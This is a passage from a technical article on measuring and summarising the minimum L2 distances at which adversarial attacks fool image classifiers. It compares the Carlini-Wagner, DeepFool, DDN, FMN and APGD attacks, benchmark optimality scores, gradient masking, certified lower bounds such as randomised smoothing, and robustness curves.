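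Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, ran a similar test against a distilled network. The Carlini-Wagner attack's highest success rate was 88%, also at κ = 40, and it almost never succeeded at κ = 0. Its success rate fell at higher values of κ, and the researchers suggest that the optimiser may then fail to reach the required lead.

A distance measured with κ above 0 is still an upper bound on the minimum distance, but it is deliberately loose. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 when they measured distances. The same κ also adds different amounts of distance on different models, because it is in units of logits, whose scale varies between models. The absolute values of the ten logits summed to an average of 5.8 for their ordinary MNIST network and 482 for the distilled one. A κ of 20 is therefore very large for the ordinary network and small for the distilled one.

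### Attacks that do without the weight c

The search for c is slow. Rony and colleagues needed more than 35 hours to attack 1,000 ImageNet photographs with the Carlini-Wagner attack. Their own attack took less than 10 minutes because it doesn't need c.

DeepFool, the 2015 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, instead uses the first-order formula from the previous section. At each step it estimates the distance to the boundary with every rival class and moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary. It repeats this from each new point until the label changes. The steps often converge on the boundary without crossing it, so the attack ends by making the total perturbation 2% longer.

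DeepFool stops at the first wrong label it reaches, which can be far from the minimum. The earlier one-coordinate logit gap of 1 − 2t − 4t² reaches zero at t = 0.31, but DeepFool's first step goes to 0.5, where the label is already wrong, so it stops there. With many coordinates, DeepFool can also miss the minimum because each step takes the shortest route from the current point, and the sum of these steps need not be the shortest route from the source image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the method greedy and do not guarantee that it finds the minimum, although they believe its perturbations come close.

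Rony and colleagues' attack, DDN ("decoupled direction and norm"), changes the perturbation's direction and its length, or radius, separately. The radius starts at 1. In each iteration, DDN moves the image a short way along the gradient of the cross-entropy. It reduces the radius by 5% if the previous image was adversarial and increases it by 5% if not. It then rescales the perturbation to that radius and clips any invalid pixel values. DDN returns the closest adversarial example it found.

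In the one-coordinate example, DDN's radius shrinks to about 0.31 in roughly 25 iterations and then moves back and forth across the boundary. A 5% increase and a 5% decrease multiply the radius by 0.9975, so it slowly shrinks and the search becomes finer. Cross-entropy does less harm here than in a weighted sum because DDN uses only the loss gradient's direction and changes the radius based on the label alone.

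Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, extended this idea to the L0, L1 and L∞ norms. (L1 is the sum of the absolute changes.) Their attack, FMN, differs from DDN in several ways:

- It treats the radius as an upper limit, so the perturbation can be shorter.
- It follows the gradient of the logit gap instead of cross-entropy.
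- Until it finds a first adversarial example, it sets the radius with the first-order formula, adding the gap divided by its gradient norm to the current length.
- After that it changes the radius by a percentage that shrinks over the run, so the swings across the boundary die down.

In the one-coordinate example, FMN's first estimate of the radius is 0.5, the same as DeepFool's first step. FMN then shrinks the radius towards 0.31. It can also start from an image of another class, in which case it first runs 10 steps of binary search between that image and the original to get near the boundary. *HO-FMN* (2024), which tunes the attack's settings, starts with no limit on the radius so that the search can explore freely.

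In 2026, Scionis and colleagues turned Auto-Projected Gradient Descent (APGD), a strong fixed-budget attack, into the newest of these minimum-norm attacks. Like FMN, the new version estimates the first radius from the gap and the gradient, then shrinks the radius after a success and expands it after a failure. It scales its step size with the radius. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size and restarts from the best adversarial example found so far. The researchers added it to a pool of minimum-norm attacks that already included DDN and FMN, because no single attack finds the closest adversarial example for every image and model.

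### When L2 distance is a fair score

L2 distance is a fair score for an attack that tries to minimise it. If two such attacks start from the same image and target the same classifier, the one that finds the smaller distance has done better. This applies to DeepFool, DDN and the L2 versions of FMN and APGD.

The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum, and the image with the lowest sum may not have the shortest perturbation. Chen and colleagues therefore keep the least distorted of all the successful examples from a run. A program that returned the last image, or the one with the lowest sum, could report a larger distance from the same search.

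Chen and colleagues' own attack shows how much the selection rule can matter. EAD minimises

c · f(x') + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖²

where ‖δ‖₁ is the L1 norm. With β = 0 this is the Carlini-Wagner objective. A larger β favours perturbations that change few pixels. On MNIST, raising β from 0 to 0.01 cut the average L1 size for a random target from 22.6 to 13.6, but the average L2 distance rose from 1.95 to 2.40. The attack succeeded every time at both settings.

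With β at 0.001 on CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance was 0.502 when the attack kept the successful adversarial example with the lowest combined L1 and L2 term, and 0.613 when it kept the one with the lowest L1 distance. The classifier and the objective were the same in both cases.

### When the attack and the report use different norms

The L2 distance is much harder to interpret if the attack was minimising or limiting another norm. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, and the usual L∞ budget for them is 8/255. An attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 produces a perturbation with an L2 size of

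√3,072 × 8/255 = 1.74

The usual L2 budget for the same images is 0.5. The 1.74 is the L∞ budget multiplied by √d, and a one-step attack that moves every value up or down by ε produces it for any model and any image, apart from values that would leave the valid range. Comparing it with results from L2 attacks could therefore lead someone to conclude wrongly that the model is extremely robust. For 224×224 colour photographs, the usual L∞ budget of 4/255 allows an L2 size of 6.1, while the usual L2 budget is 3.0.

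The mismatch also affects L∞ attacks that look for a small perturbation. For each image, Chen and colleagues found the smallest L∞ budget at which an iterative attack reached a random target. They then measured the perturbations from this attack and from the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack under both norms. Both attacks succeeded on every image.

| Images | L2 size, L2 attack | L2 size, L∞ attack | L∞ size, L2 attack | L∞ size, L∞ attack |
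|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.972 | 3.472 | 0.514 | 0.227 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.392 | 0.68 | 0.044 | 0.018 |
| ImageNet | 0.705 | 2.079 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Each attack finds smaller perturbations than the other when they are measured in its own norm. The ImageNet network looks about three times as robust under the L∞ attack as under the L2 attack when perturbations are measured by L2 distance, and the reverse is true when they are measured by L∞ size. The L∞ attack's perturbations also have a smaller L2 size than the √d formula allows. On CIFAR-10, their average L∞ size of 0.018 would allow an L2 size of about 1.0, but the measured average is 0.68. The L2 distance of an L∞ attack therefore cannot be calculated from its budget alone.

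The L2 distances of examples found by an L∞ attack are valid upper bounds on the minimum L2 distance, but looser than the bounds an L2 attack would give. A comparison between two models is therefore unreliable if one model's distance comes from an L2 attack and the other's from an L∞ attack.

### Rounding to whole pixel values

Attacks usually treat a pixel value as any number between 0 and 1, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. To save an adversarial example in such a file, the attacker has to round its pixel values, which can make the attack fail.

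Suppose a perturbation has an L2 size of 0.2 and spreads evenly over a 224×224 colour image. The image has 150,528 values, so each one changes by

0.2 / √150,528 × 255 ≈ 0.13 grey levels

The source image consists of whole numbers, so a change of 0.13 rounds back to zero at every value, and the saved file would be identical to the source image. The table gives the L2 size at which an evenly spread change reaches half a grey level. Below that size, rounding erases the change completely.

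| Images | Number of values, d | L2 size of an even half-level change |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28×28 grey | 784 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 32×32 colour | 3,072 | 0.11 |
| 224×224 colour | 150,528 | 0.76 |
| 299×299 colour | 268,203 | 1.02 |

A perturbation can survive being saved to a file at a smaller L2 size if it is concentrated in fewer values. The smallest change a file can hold is one grey level in one value, which has an L2 size of 1/255, or about 0.004. At an L2 distance of 0.2, at most 2,601 values can differ from the source image by one level each, which is under 2% of the values in a 224×224 colour image.

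Such examples exist. Rony and colleagues rounded the image in every DDN iteration, so the attack counted only whole-number images as successes. On 299×299 ImageNet photographs, it still reached an average distance of 0.36, well below the 1.02 in the table. At that distance, at most about 8,500 of the image's 268,203 values can differ from the source.

Rounding pixel values only at the end can make an attack fail. Carlini and Wagner round each value to the nearest whole number and, if the attack no longer works, change one pixel value at a time until it does. This never failed in their tests, and they count an attack as successful only after rounding. *DMS* (2024) uses the gradient to decide whether to round each value up or down, so that rounding pushes the image towards the wrong label.

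Rounding pixel values causes the most trouble for attacks that find the smallest distances, because they stop just past the boundary. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) found that rounding sometimes moved such images back into the correct class, so the Carlini-Wagner attack and an L2 version of projected gradient descent failed more often. Rounding made almost no difference when the perturbations were large, especially on small images such as MNIST digits. Carlini and Wagner note that it rarely matters for a one-step attack that changes each value by 0.1, or about 25 grey levels.

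Rounding can also make a perturbation longer. If the perturbation typically changes values by several levels, the rounding errors are spread fairly evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 levels. Over a 224×224 colour image, their combined L2 size is about 0.44. The errors are nearly independent of the perturbation, so the squared L2 sizes of the two add, and a distance of 3.0 grows only to about 3.03.

Whether an attack should round pixel values to whole numbers depends on the purpose of the measurement. The network accepts fractional values, so the unrounded distance describes where the classifier's boundary lies. An attacker who has to submit an image file needs the distance to the nearest adversarial example made of whole numbers, and that distance is equal or larger. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) treats these as two kinds of adversarial example and proposes an attack that searches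 among whole-number images from the start.

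## How close does a measured distance come to the true minimum?

A measured distance is an upper bound on the minimum distance, but the attack doesn't show how loose that bound is. Any error makes the model look more robust than it is, so a weak attack can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose that for one image the minimum distance is 0.20 for model A and 0.15 for model B. If an attack overshoots the minimum by 10% on A and by 60% on B, the measured distances are 0.22 and 0.24, and B looks more robust. To prove that A is more robust for this image, a researcher would need a lower bound for A that is higher than the upper bound for B.

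### Comparing attacks with each other

The exact minimum can't be computed in practice for large networks, so most tests compare attacks with each other. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, including 42 L2 implementations on CIFAR-10. They built the benchmark because researchers who introduce a new attack usually compare it with older ones using their own methods and choice of models, and give the attacks unequal amounts of computation.

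Each attack gets at most 2,000 queries per image. A query is one pass through the network, either forwards to compute the logits or backwards to compute a gradient, so most attacks can take about 1,000 steps. Once an attack uses up its queries, the benchmark returns only correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can make no more progress. The benchmark also keeps the closest adversarial example from the whole run, because some programs return only the last one. Fixed-budget attacks run several times within the same query limit to search for the smallest perturbation budget at which they succeed.

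The reference for each image is the smallest distance that any of the tested attacks found. To score an attack against it, Cinà and colleagues use robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly when perturbations can be as large as a given budget. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives a robustness curve. A stronger attack makes the curve fall sooner, which leaves less area under it. If ρ is the model's accuracy on unmodified images and ε₀ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, then

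optimality = (ρε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (ρε₀ − area under the reference curve)

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. An attack that matches the reference on every image scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%.

Suppose a model classifies three images correctly and their reference distances are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Then ε₀ is 0.6, and the area under the reference curve is the average distance, 0.4. An attack that finds distances of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 has an area of 0.467, so its score is (0.6 − 0.467)/(0.6 − 0.4), or about 67%, although its average distance is only 17% too large.

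On real test sets the score can instead make an attack look more accurate than it is, because the most resistant image sets ε₀ and most other images may have much smaller distances. If the average reference distance is 0.15 and ε₀ is 1, an attack whose distances are all 20% too large still scores about 96%. An optimality score is useful for ranking attacks, but it can't be converted into a percentage error in the distance.

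The table gives L2 optimality scores for some well-known attacks on the five CIFAR-10 models in the benchmark.

| Attack (program) | No defence | Certified defence | Adversarial training, unseen attacks | Obfuscated gradients | Adversarial training, extra data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN (Foolbox) | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD (original) | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
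| FMN (AdvLib) | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| Carlini-Wagner (AdvLib) | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| DeepFool (Foolbox) | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |

DDN and APGD tie for the highest average, at 92.9%. The Carlini-Wagner attack is at a disadvantage because its designers gave it up to 200,000 steps per image and the benchmark allows about 1,000. All five attacks come closest to the reference on the undefended model, so a researcher who measures an undefended and a defended model with the same attack may overestimate the benefit of the defence.

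Two implementations of the same attack can also give very different results. On ImageNet in L2, APGD scored 95.9% in the AdvLib library and 36.2in its original version. Cinà and colleagues found that the original used a cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used a ratio of logit gaps, which doesn't change when all the logits are multiplied by a constant. The loss may not fully explain the gap, because it was the original version that tied for first place on CIFAR-10.

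The basic iterative method, a simple attack that takes repeated gradient steps, also scored differently depending on the library. Its average L2 score on CIFAR-10 was 88.3% in Foolbox and 22.6% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). To judge how close a reported distance is to the true minimum, a reader therefore needs to know the program and its settings as well as the name of the attack.

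### Combining attacks

No attack in the benchmark scored 100%, so running several attacks and keeping the smallest distance for each image gives a tighter bound than any one of them alone. The standard combination is AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, two of which are versions of APGD. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, bases its rankings on AutoAttack.

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues published ensembles of minimum-norm attacks as an alternative. They started from a pool that included random restarts and runs aimed at each of the nine most likely wrong classes. A selection procedure then repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack improved the combined optimality most per added query. They stopped at totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. They selected the attacks on 17 models and tested the ensembles on 13 others to check that the choice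 carried over.

DDN was in the pool, but the L2 ensembles do not include it. They consist of two other minimum-norm attacks, ALMA and PDGD, and the minimum-norm version of APGD described in the previous section. Attacks are selected only for how much they improve on what the others have already found, so even a strong attack can be left out if it adds too little.

At the usual L2 budgets of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3.0 for ImageNet, the ensembles reduced robust accuracy at least as much as AutoAttack did on all 13 test models, even with 4,000 queries to AutoAttack's maximum of 7,006. With 12,000 queries, robust accuracy was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than under AutoAttack. The largest difference was on an ImageNet model that kept 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the ensemble.

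The researchers also compared the whole robustness curves. AutoAttack works at one budget at a time and does not return a minimum distance, so they ran it at ten budgets per model and interpolated between them. AutoAttack's L2 optimality averaged 97.1% on the 13 models, against 98.8% for the ensemble with 4,000 queries and 99.6% with 12,000. The largest ensemble scored higher on 12 of the 13.

The ensembles had no such advantage under L∞, where robust accuracy at the usual budget was on average 0.2 points lower with AutoAttack than with the ensembles. Scionis and colleagues suggest that L∞ attacks are already close to their limit because researchers have concentrated on that norm. Better attacks would probably lower published L2 results more than L∞ results.

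Even an optimality of 99.6% only measures closeness to the best distance found by the attacks in the pool, which is an upper bound on the true minimum. If all the attacks miss a closer adversarial example, the reference distance is too large, but the scores remain high. Adding a better attack to the pool would lower the reference distance and the scores of the older attacks.

Attacks that work in similar ways are more likely to fail together. Every attack in this pool uses gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not faithfully evaluate models with obfuscated gradients or non-differentiable parts. They propose adding black-box attacks, which use only the model's outputs.

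### Gradient masking

Researchers use the term gradient masking when a model is easy to fool but its gradients don't help an attack find adversarial examples. Suppose the four-pixel classifier first rounds each pixel value to the nearest 0.1. Rounding doesn't change the source image, (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8), or its label, "light". But it also removes any very small change to a pixel, so the gradient at the image is zero and a gradient-based attack has no direction to move in.

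Adversarial examples still exist. Lowering three of the pixels by slightly more than 0.05 each makes them round down by 0.1. The "light" logit falls to 1.7, below the "dark" logit of 1.8, and the label changes. The minimum distance is just over √(3 × 0.05²), or 0.087, compared with 0.1 for the classifier without rounding. The rounding has moved the boundary closer to the input while making an ordinary gradient attack fail.

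In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year. They found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from the design of the defence. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

One of these defences, tested on ImageNet photographs using L2 distance, altered each image before classifying it. One version deleted random pixels and filled them in again, and another replaced small patches with similar patches from unmodified images. Both steps are random and have no usable gradient. The designers reported that the strongest versions kept more than 60% accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues reproduced this result. Athalye and colleagues then used a better attack to reduce accuracy to 0% at the smallest perturbation size the designers had considered.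 This attack also reached its randomly chosen target class every time.

The new attack approximated the missing gradient. The altered image looks much like the original, so the attack ran the defence normally when computing the logits but treated it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. It handled the randomness by averaging gradients over many random versions of the altered image. The approximation also works on the toy classifier. Following a gradient that ignores the rounding lowers all four pixels equally, and the label changes at a distance of just over 0.1, close to the minimum of 0.087.

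Athalye and colleagues list several results that suggest gradient masking:

- A single gradient step works better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack works better than one with full access to the model.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation size still fails on some images.
- Random sampling within a budget finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
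- A larger budget does not increase the success rate.

These signs of obfuscated gradients may not catch every case, and AttackBench contains an example. On the CIFAR-10 model with obfuscated gradients, Foolbox's version of DeepFool found an adversarial example for every image, so it passed the test that an attack with no limit on perturbation size should always succeed. Its optimality score was only 0.9%, while APGD scored 92.8% on the same model in its original version and 95.8% in AdvLib. DeepFool divides the logit gap by the gradient norm to decide how far to move, so a misleadingly small gradient can make it overshoot the boundary by a wide margin. An attack can therefore succeed on every image and still return distances that are poor estimates of the minimum.

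### Exact minimum distances for small networks

For a small enough network, a computer can find the true minimum. Carlini, Katz and colleagues did this in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) with Reluplex, a program that proves statements about ReLU networks. Given an image and a distance, Reluplex either finds an adversarial example within that distance or proves that none exists.

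The researchers ran the Carlini-Wagner attack to get an upper bound on the minimum distance, then repeatedly halved the interval between the lower and upper bounds. If Reluplex found an adversarial example within a given distance, they lowered the upper bound. If it proved there was none, they raised the lower bound. They stopped when the bounds were less than 0.001 apart.

Their MNIST network had only 72 hidden units and classified 97% of digits correctly. They tested ten images with all nine wrong digits as targets, both on this network and on an adversarially trained version. They measured distances in L∞ and L1 rather than L2 because Reluplex handles linear constraints and ReLU units, which can represent an absolute value but not the squares in the L2 norm.

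| Network and norm | Cases solved | Average attack distance | Average minimum distance | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack came fairly close on average, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the distance it found. The errors clustered by image. For one picture of a 9, the true minimum was between 21% and 47% smaller, depending on the target. The researchers traced the worst errors to gradients that initially led away from the nearest adversarial example. Starting from random points nearby didn't help much. The attack found the true minimum when they started it a short way in that direction, but a real attacker would not know the direction. Random restarts may therefore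 give similar distances that are all larger than the true minimum.

These averages cover only the cases that Reluplex could solve in time. For the ordinary network under L∞, the average attack distance was 0.042 in the solved cases and 0.063 over all 90 cases, so the harder cases may have larger errors.

The attack was more accurate for comparing the two networks than for finding individual minima. Reluplex solved 35 of the L∞ cases for both networks. In those cases, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, and the average attack distance from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3. An attack that overshoots by a similar percentage on two models still gives a good estimate of the ratio of their minimum distances. In 7 of the 35 cases, however, the minimum was smaller after adversarial training.

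### Randomised smoothing

Researchers can also prove a lower bound without finding the exact minimum. Randomised smoothing does this by replacing the original classifier with one that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common label. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes randomised smoothing as a leading approach to certified defence.

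Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the standard L2 guarantee in 2019. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each pixel value, p the probability of the most common label and q the probability of the next most common. The smoothed classifier's label cannot change within

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal distribution. In practice researchers often assume the worst case, in which all the remaining probability belongs to one rival. Then q = 1 − p, and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

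If the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.5 and the network gives the same label to 90% of noisy copies of an image, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.9) = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. For a CIFAR-10 image, the noise has a typical L2 length of about 28, more than 40 times the certified radius.

In the proof, the worst network that gives the same label to 90% of the noisy copies is a linear classifier, whose flat boundary lies 1.28 standard deviations of the noise from the source image. If the label's probability under noise is p and the noise has standard deviation σ, moving the image a distance r straight towards the boundary lowers that probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The probability reaches one half when r = σΦ⁻¹(p). For any other network with the same p, the probability falls no faster, so the majority label stays the same at least that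 far from the source image.

For a linear classifier the certified radius equals the minimum distance, but for most networks it is smaller. Sampling limits it further, because researchers have to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, researchers can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.99993, so the certified radius can be at most about 3.8σ, or 1.9 when σ is 0.5, however far away the boundary is.

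The guarantee has a small chance of error because it relies on sampling, and it applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may have much closer adversarial examples, so a fair comparison with an upper bound requires an attack on the smoothed classifier.

### CLEVER and why it can exceed the minimum

Weng and colleagues (2018) estimate the Lipschitz bound with a method called CLEVER. They sample points around the image in batches and record the largest gradient norm in each batch. They then fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to these maxima and use that limit as their estimate of the Lipschitz constant. The resulting score is a lower bound on the minimum distance only if the estimate is large enough.

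Goodfellow objected the same year that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate the distance. With the classifier with rounded pixels, for example, almost every sampled gradient is zero, so the estimated constant is zero, and dividing the logit gap by it gives an infinite distance. The true minimum is 0.087. Gradient masking also makes a gradient attack fail on this classifier. Both errors make the model look robust, so agreement between the attack and CLEVER is weak evidence that it is.

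In *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024) compared CLEVER with attacks on 500 CIFAR-10 images. For the L2 upper bound, they took gradient steps of 0.005 until the label changed, ran the Carlini-Wagner attack separately, and kept the smaller distance for each image. They wrote their own stopping rule because several attacks in the ART library either used their whole budget or stopped at unnecessarily large distances.

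The comparison covers three models: a standard one, one trained with random image changes and noise, and one trained adversarially. A CLEVER score that exceeds the attack distance for the same image cannot be a lower bound on the true minimum distance, so the last column counts scores that are certainly wrong.

| Model | Average attack distance | Average CLEVER score | Distance ÷ score | CLEVER scores certainly wrong |
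|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.146 | 0.090 | 1.6 | 15.3% |
| Random changes and noise | 0.305 | 0.161 | 1.9 | 17.5% |
| Adversarial training | 1.778 | 0.402 | 4.4 | 13.9% |

The percentages in the last column are lower bounds on the error rate. A stronger attack would lower some of the distances, and more CLEVER scores could then be too high. This is a real possibility because the researchers ran the Carlini-Wagner attack for only 40 iterations, or 100 on the adversarially trained model.

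On the standard model, increasing the sampling from the smallest setting to the largest reduced the share of scores that were certainly wrong from 37.3% to 15.3%, but the largest setting took more than 18 hours for the 500 images. Siedel and colleagues suspect that training with random noise made the second model look smooth at randomly sampled points while leaving steeper directions that the samples missed. They conclude that a reliable lower bound needs a method with a guarantee.

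If the CLEVER scores were proven lower bounds, they would be strong evidence that the adversarially trained model is the most robust of the three, because its average score, 0.402, is higher than the average attack distance of either of the others. But the scores are only estimates, so the evidence that it is more robust comes mainly from the attacks. Its average attack distance is also partly an assumption, because the attacks failed on 4% of the images and the researchers assigned those images the largest distance found for any other image.

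### How wide is the gap between the bounds?

The ratio of an upper bound to a lower bound limits how far either can be from the true minimum. If an attack finds an adversarial example at distance 3 and the proven lower bound is 1, the attack distance is at most three times the minimum. The ratio alone does not determine how much of the gap comes from a weak attack and how much from a loose lower bound.

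*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compares attack distances with certified radii on the task of predicting the rotation of an MNIST digit. The output is a number rather than a class, so the result carries over to classifiers only loosely. For 82 images, the distance found by an attack was on average 3.41 times the certified radius, and most of the ratios were between 2 and 5. The average excludes 18 more images for which the attack did not succeed within its search limit of 5.0. All the certified radii were below that limit, but without an upper bound from the attack, the gap for those 18 images is unknown.

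The paper describes this gap as comparable to the one for classifiers, where true robustness is often at least twice the certified value. On the small MNIST network that Reluplex could solve, the attack's average error was only about 12%. If attacks do nearly as well on larger networks, most of a two- to fivefold gap exists because the lower bound is too low. The exact results cover only the small network, so they cannot confirm this for large ones, and a model with masked gradients could be an exception.

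## How should distances be summarised over many images?

A robustness test usually produces a separate distance for each of hundreds or thousands of images. Papers then report one or two summary numbers, and the choice of summary can affect which model looks more robust.

Suppose researchers attack two models on the same ten images and find these L2 distances, in ascending order. Each model mislabels one unmodified image, which has a distance of 0.

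- Model A: 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3, 3.5
- Model B: 0, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean distance | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Median distance | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum distance over the ten images | 0 | 0 |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 0.25 | 70% | 90% |
| Robust accuracy at a budget of 1 | 20% | 0% |

A is ahead on the mean and at the larger budget, B is ahead at the smaller budget, and they are tied on the other two summaries.

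The mean can depend heavily on a few images. A's other nine distances add up to 4.5, the same total as all ten of B's, so A's lead comes entirely from the image at 3.5. The median is insensitive to such outliers, but also to most other changes. If A's distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all fell to 0.01, its median would still be 0.5. The minimum is 0 for any model that misclassifies even one unmodified image. Robust accuracy at 0.25 counts an image at 0.3 the same as one at 3.5.

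Researchers use both the mean and the median. For attacks with no limit on distance, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) calls the mean or median distance the most useful single number. The competition described in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) ranked models by median L2 distance to limit the effect of outliers. The winning team's paper, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), reports a lead of 11.41% over the runner-up in mean distance, which may differ from the lead in the official score.

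### From sorted distances to a robustness curve

An image counts towards robust accuracy if its distance is larger than the budget, so the sorted distances give the robust accuracy at every budget. A's curve starts at 90%, its accuracy on unmodified images, and drops by 10 points at each distance in the list, to 80% at 0.1, 70% at 0.2, and so on until it reaches zero at 3.5. B's curve stays at 90% up to 0.3 and reaches zero at 0.7. B's curve is higher between 0.1 and 0.5, and A's is higher after that.

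The median is the budget at which the curve passes 50%. For a model with low accuracy, the median describes only its most fragile images. If a model classifies 55% of unmodified images correctly, its curve passes 50% once an attack succeeds on one in eleven of those images. If accuracy is below 50%, the median is 0.

The mean is the area under the curve. With n images, each one adds 1/n to the height of the curve from a budget of 0 up to its own distance dᵢ. That is a rectangle with an area of dᵢ/n, and adding up the rectangles gives

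area under the curve = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n = mean distance

A misclassified image has a distance of 0, so its rectangle has no width and adds nothing to the area. For model A the area is 8.0/10 = 0.80. The area equals the mean distance only if the curve continues until it reaches zero. If the curve stops at a budget of 1, every larger distance counts as 1, and A's area falls to 0.52 while B's stays at 0.45.

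The area also equals the accuracy on unmodified images times the mean distance over the images the model gets right. For A this is 0.9 × 0.89 = 0.80. A model with 95% accuracy and a mean distance of 0.48 has the same area as one with 76% accuracy and a mean distance of 0.60. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns for this reason that areas cannot be compared fairly between models with different accuracy on unmodified images. Publishing the accuracy next to the area, or the whole curve, lets readers separate the effect of accuracy from that of distance.

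### Failed attacks

Averages that cover only successful attacks can be badly misleading. Carlini and Wagner averaged this way when comparing penalty functions, but they also reported the success rates. One penalty that performed poorly measures the gap between the target's softmax probability and the highest other probability. The table compares it with the same gap in logits, using the tanh change of variables for both.

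| Target class | Probability gap: mean distance | Probability gap: success | Logit gap: mean distance | Logit gap: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 4.55 | 80% | 1.94 | 100% |
| Random | 3.22 | 44% | 3.47 | 100% |
| Hardest | 2.93 | 18% | 6.03 | 100% |

For the hardest target, the mean distance is 2.93 with the probability gap and 6.03 with the logit gap. But the probability gap succeeded in only 18% of cases, while the logit gap succeeded in all of them, so the adversarial examples that the probability gap missed did exist. The probability gap's mean also falls as the targets get harder, although the hardest target for an image cannot be closer than the easiest. This is probably because the more distant cases fail and drop out of the average.

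The same bias can reverse a comparison between models. Suppose an attack on models A and B cannot search beyond a distance of 1. Of the nine images that A classifies correctly, the attack succeeds on seven, with a mean distance of 0.46, and fails on the two most resistant. On B it succeeds on all nine, with a mean of 0.50. A looks less robust because its mean leaves out the two images on which the attack failed.

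A summary should therefore include the failures. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (Schott, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) counts a failed attack as an infinite distance. One failure makes the mean infinite, but the median stays finite as long as the attack fails on fewer than half of the images. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) also compares attacks by their median distance, but in some cases it gives no overall score for two attacks that found too few adversarial examples.

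Brendel and colleagues instead replaced each failure with a uniform grey image. Their images have 64×64 colour pixels, or 12,288 values, so on a 0-to-1 scale the L2 distance from the source image to mid-grey can be up to 0.5 × √12,288, or about 55. A few such replacements could dominate the mean distance but would barely affect the median.

An attack with no limit on distance can always turn an image into one from another class, so Carlini and colleagues treat any failure as a sign that the attack was applied incorrectly. If the attack can't be fixed, the distance to the nearest known image that the model labels differently is a valid upper bound on the smallest adversarial distance, though usually a loose one. On MNIST, the median distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is below 9, so they rule out any claim of a larger median adversarial distance.

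When an attack has a distance limit, a failure shows only that the attack found no adversarial example within that limit. The robustness curve is complete up to the limit, and the median is known if the attack succeeded on more than half of the images. The mean can't be calculated unless researchers assume a distance for each failure.

When a test combines several attacks, researchers should take the smallest distance for each image before averaging across images. If one attack finds distances of 0.2 and 0.6 on two images and another finds 0.6 and 0.2, each attack has a mean of 0.4. The smallest distance for each image is 0.2, so the correct mean is 0.2.

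### Misclassified images

In an untargeted test, an image that the model already misclassifies should be given a distance of 0. Schott et al. and Carlini and Wagner both follow this rule, which makes the robustness curve start at the model's accuracy on unmodified images. In a targeted test, the distance is 0 only if the model already gives the image the target label.

Leaving out misclassified images can raise a model's mean distance when it makes more mistakes. Over the nine images that model A classifies correctly, its mean distance is 0.89. Suppose a change to the model makes it misclassify the image whose distance is 0.1 and leaves the other distances unchanged. The mean over the remaining eight images rises to 0.99, although the model has become worse. If misclassified images are counted as 0, the mean falls from 0.80 to 0.79.

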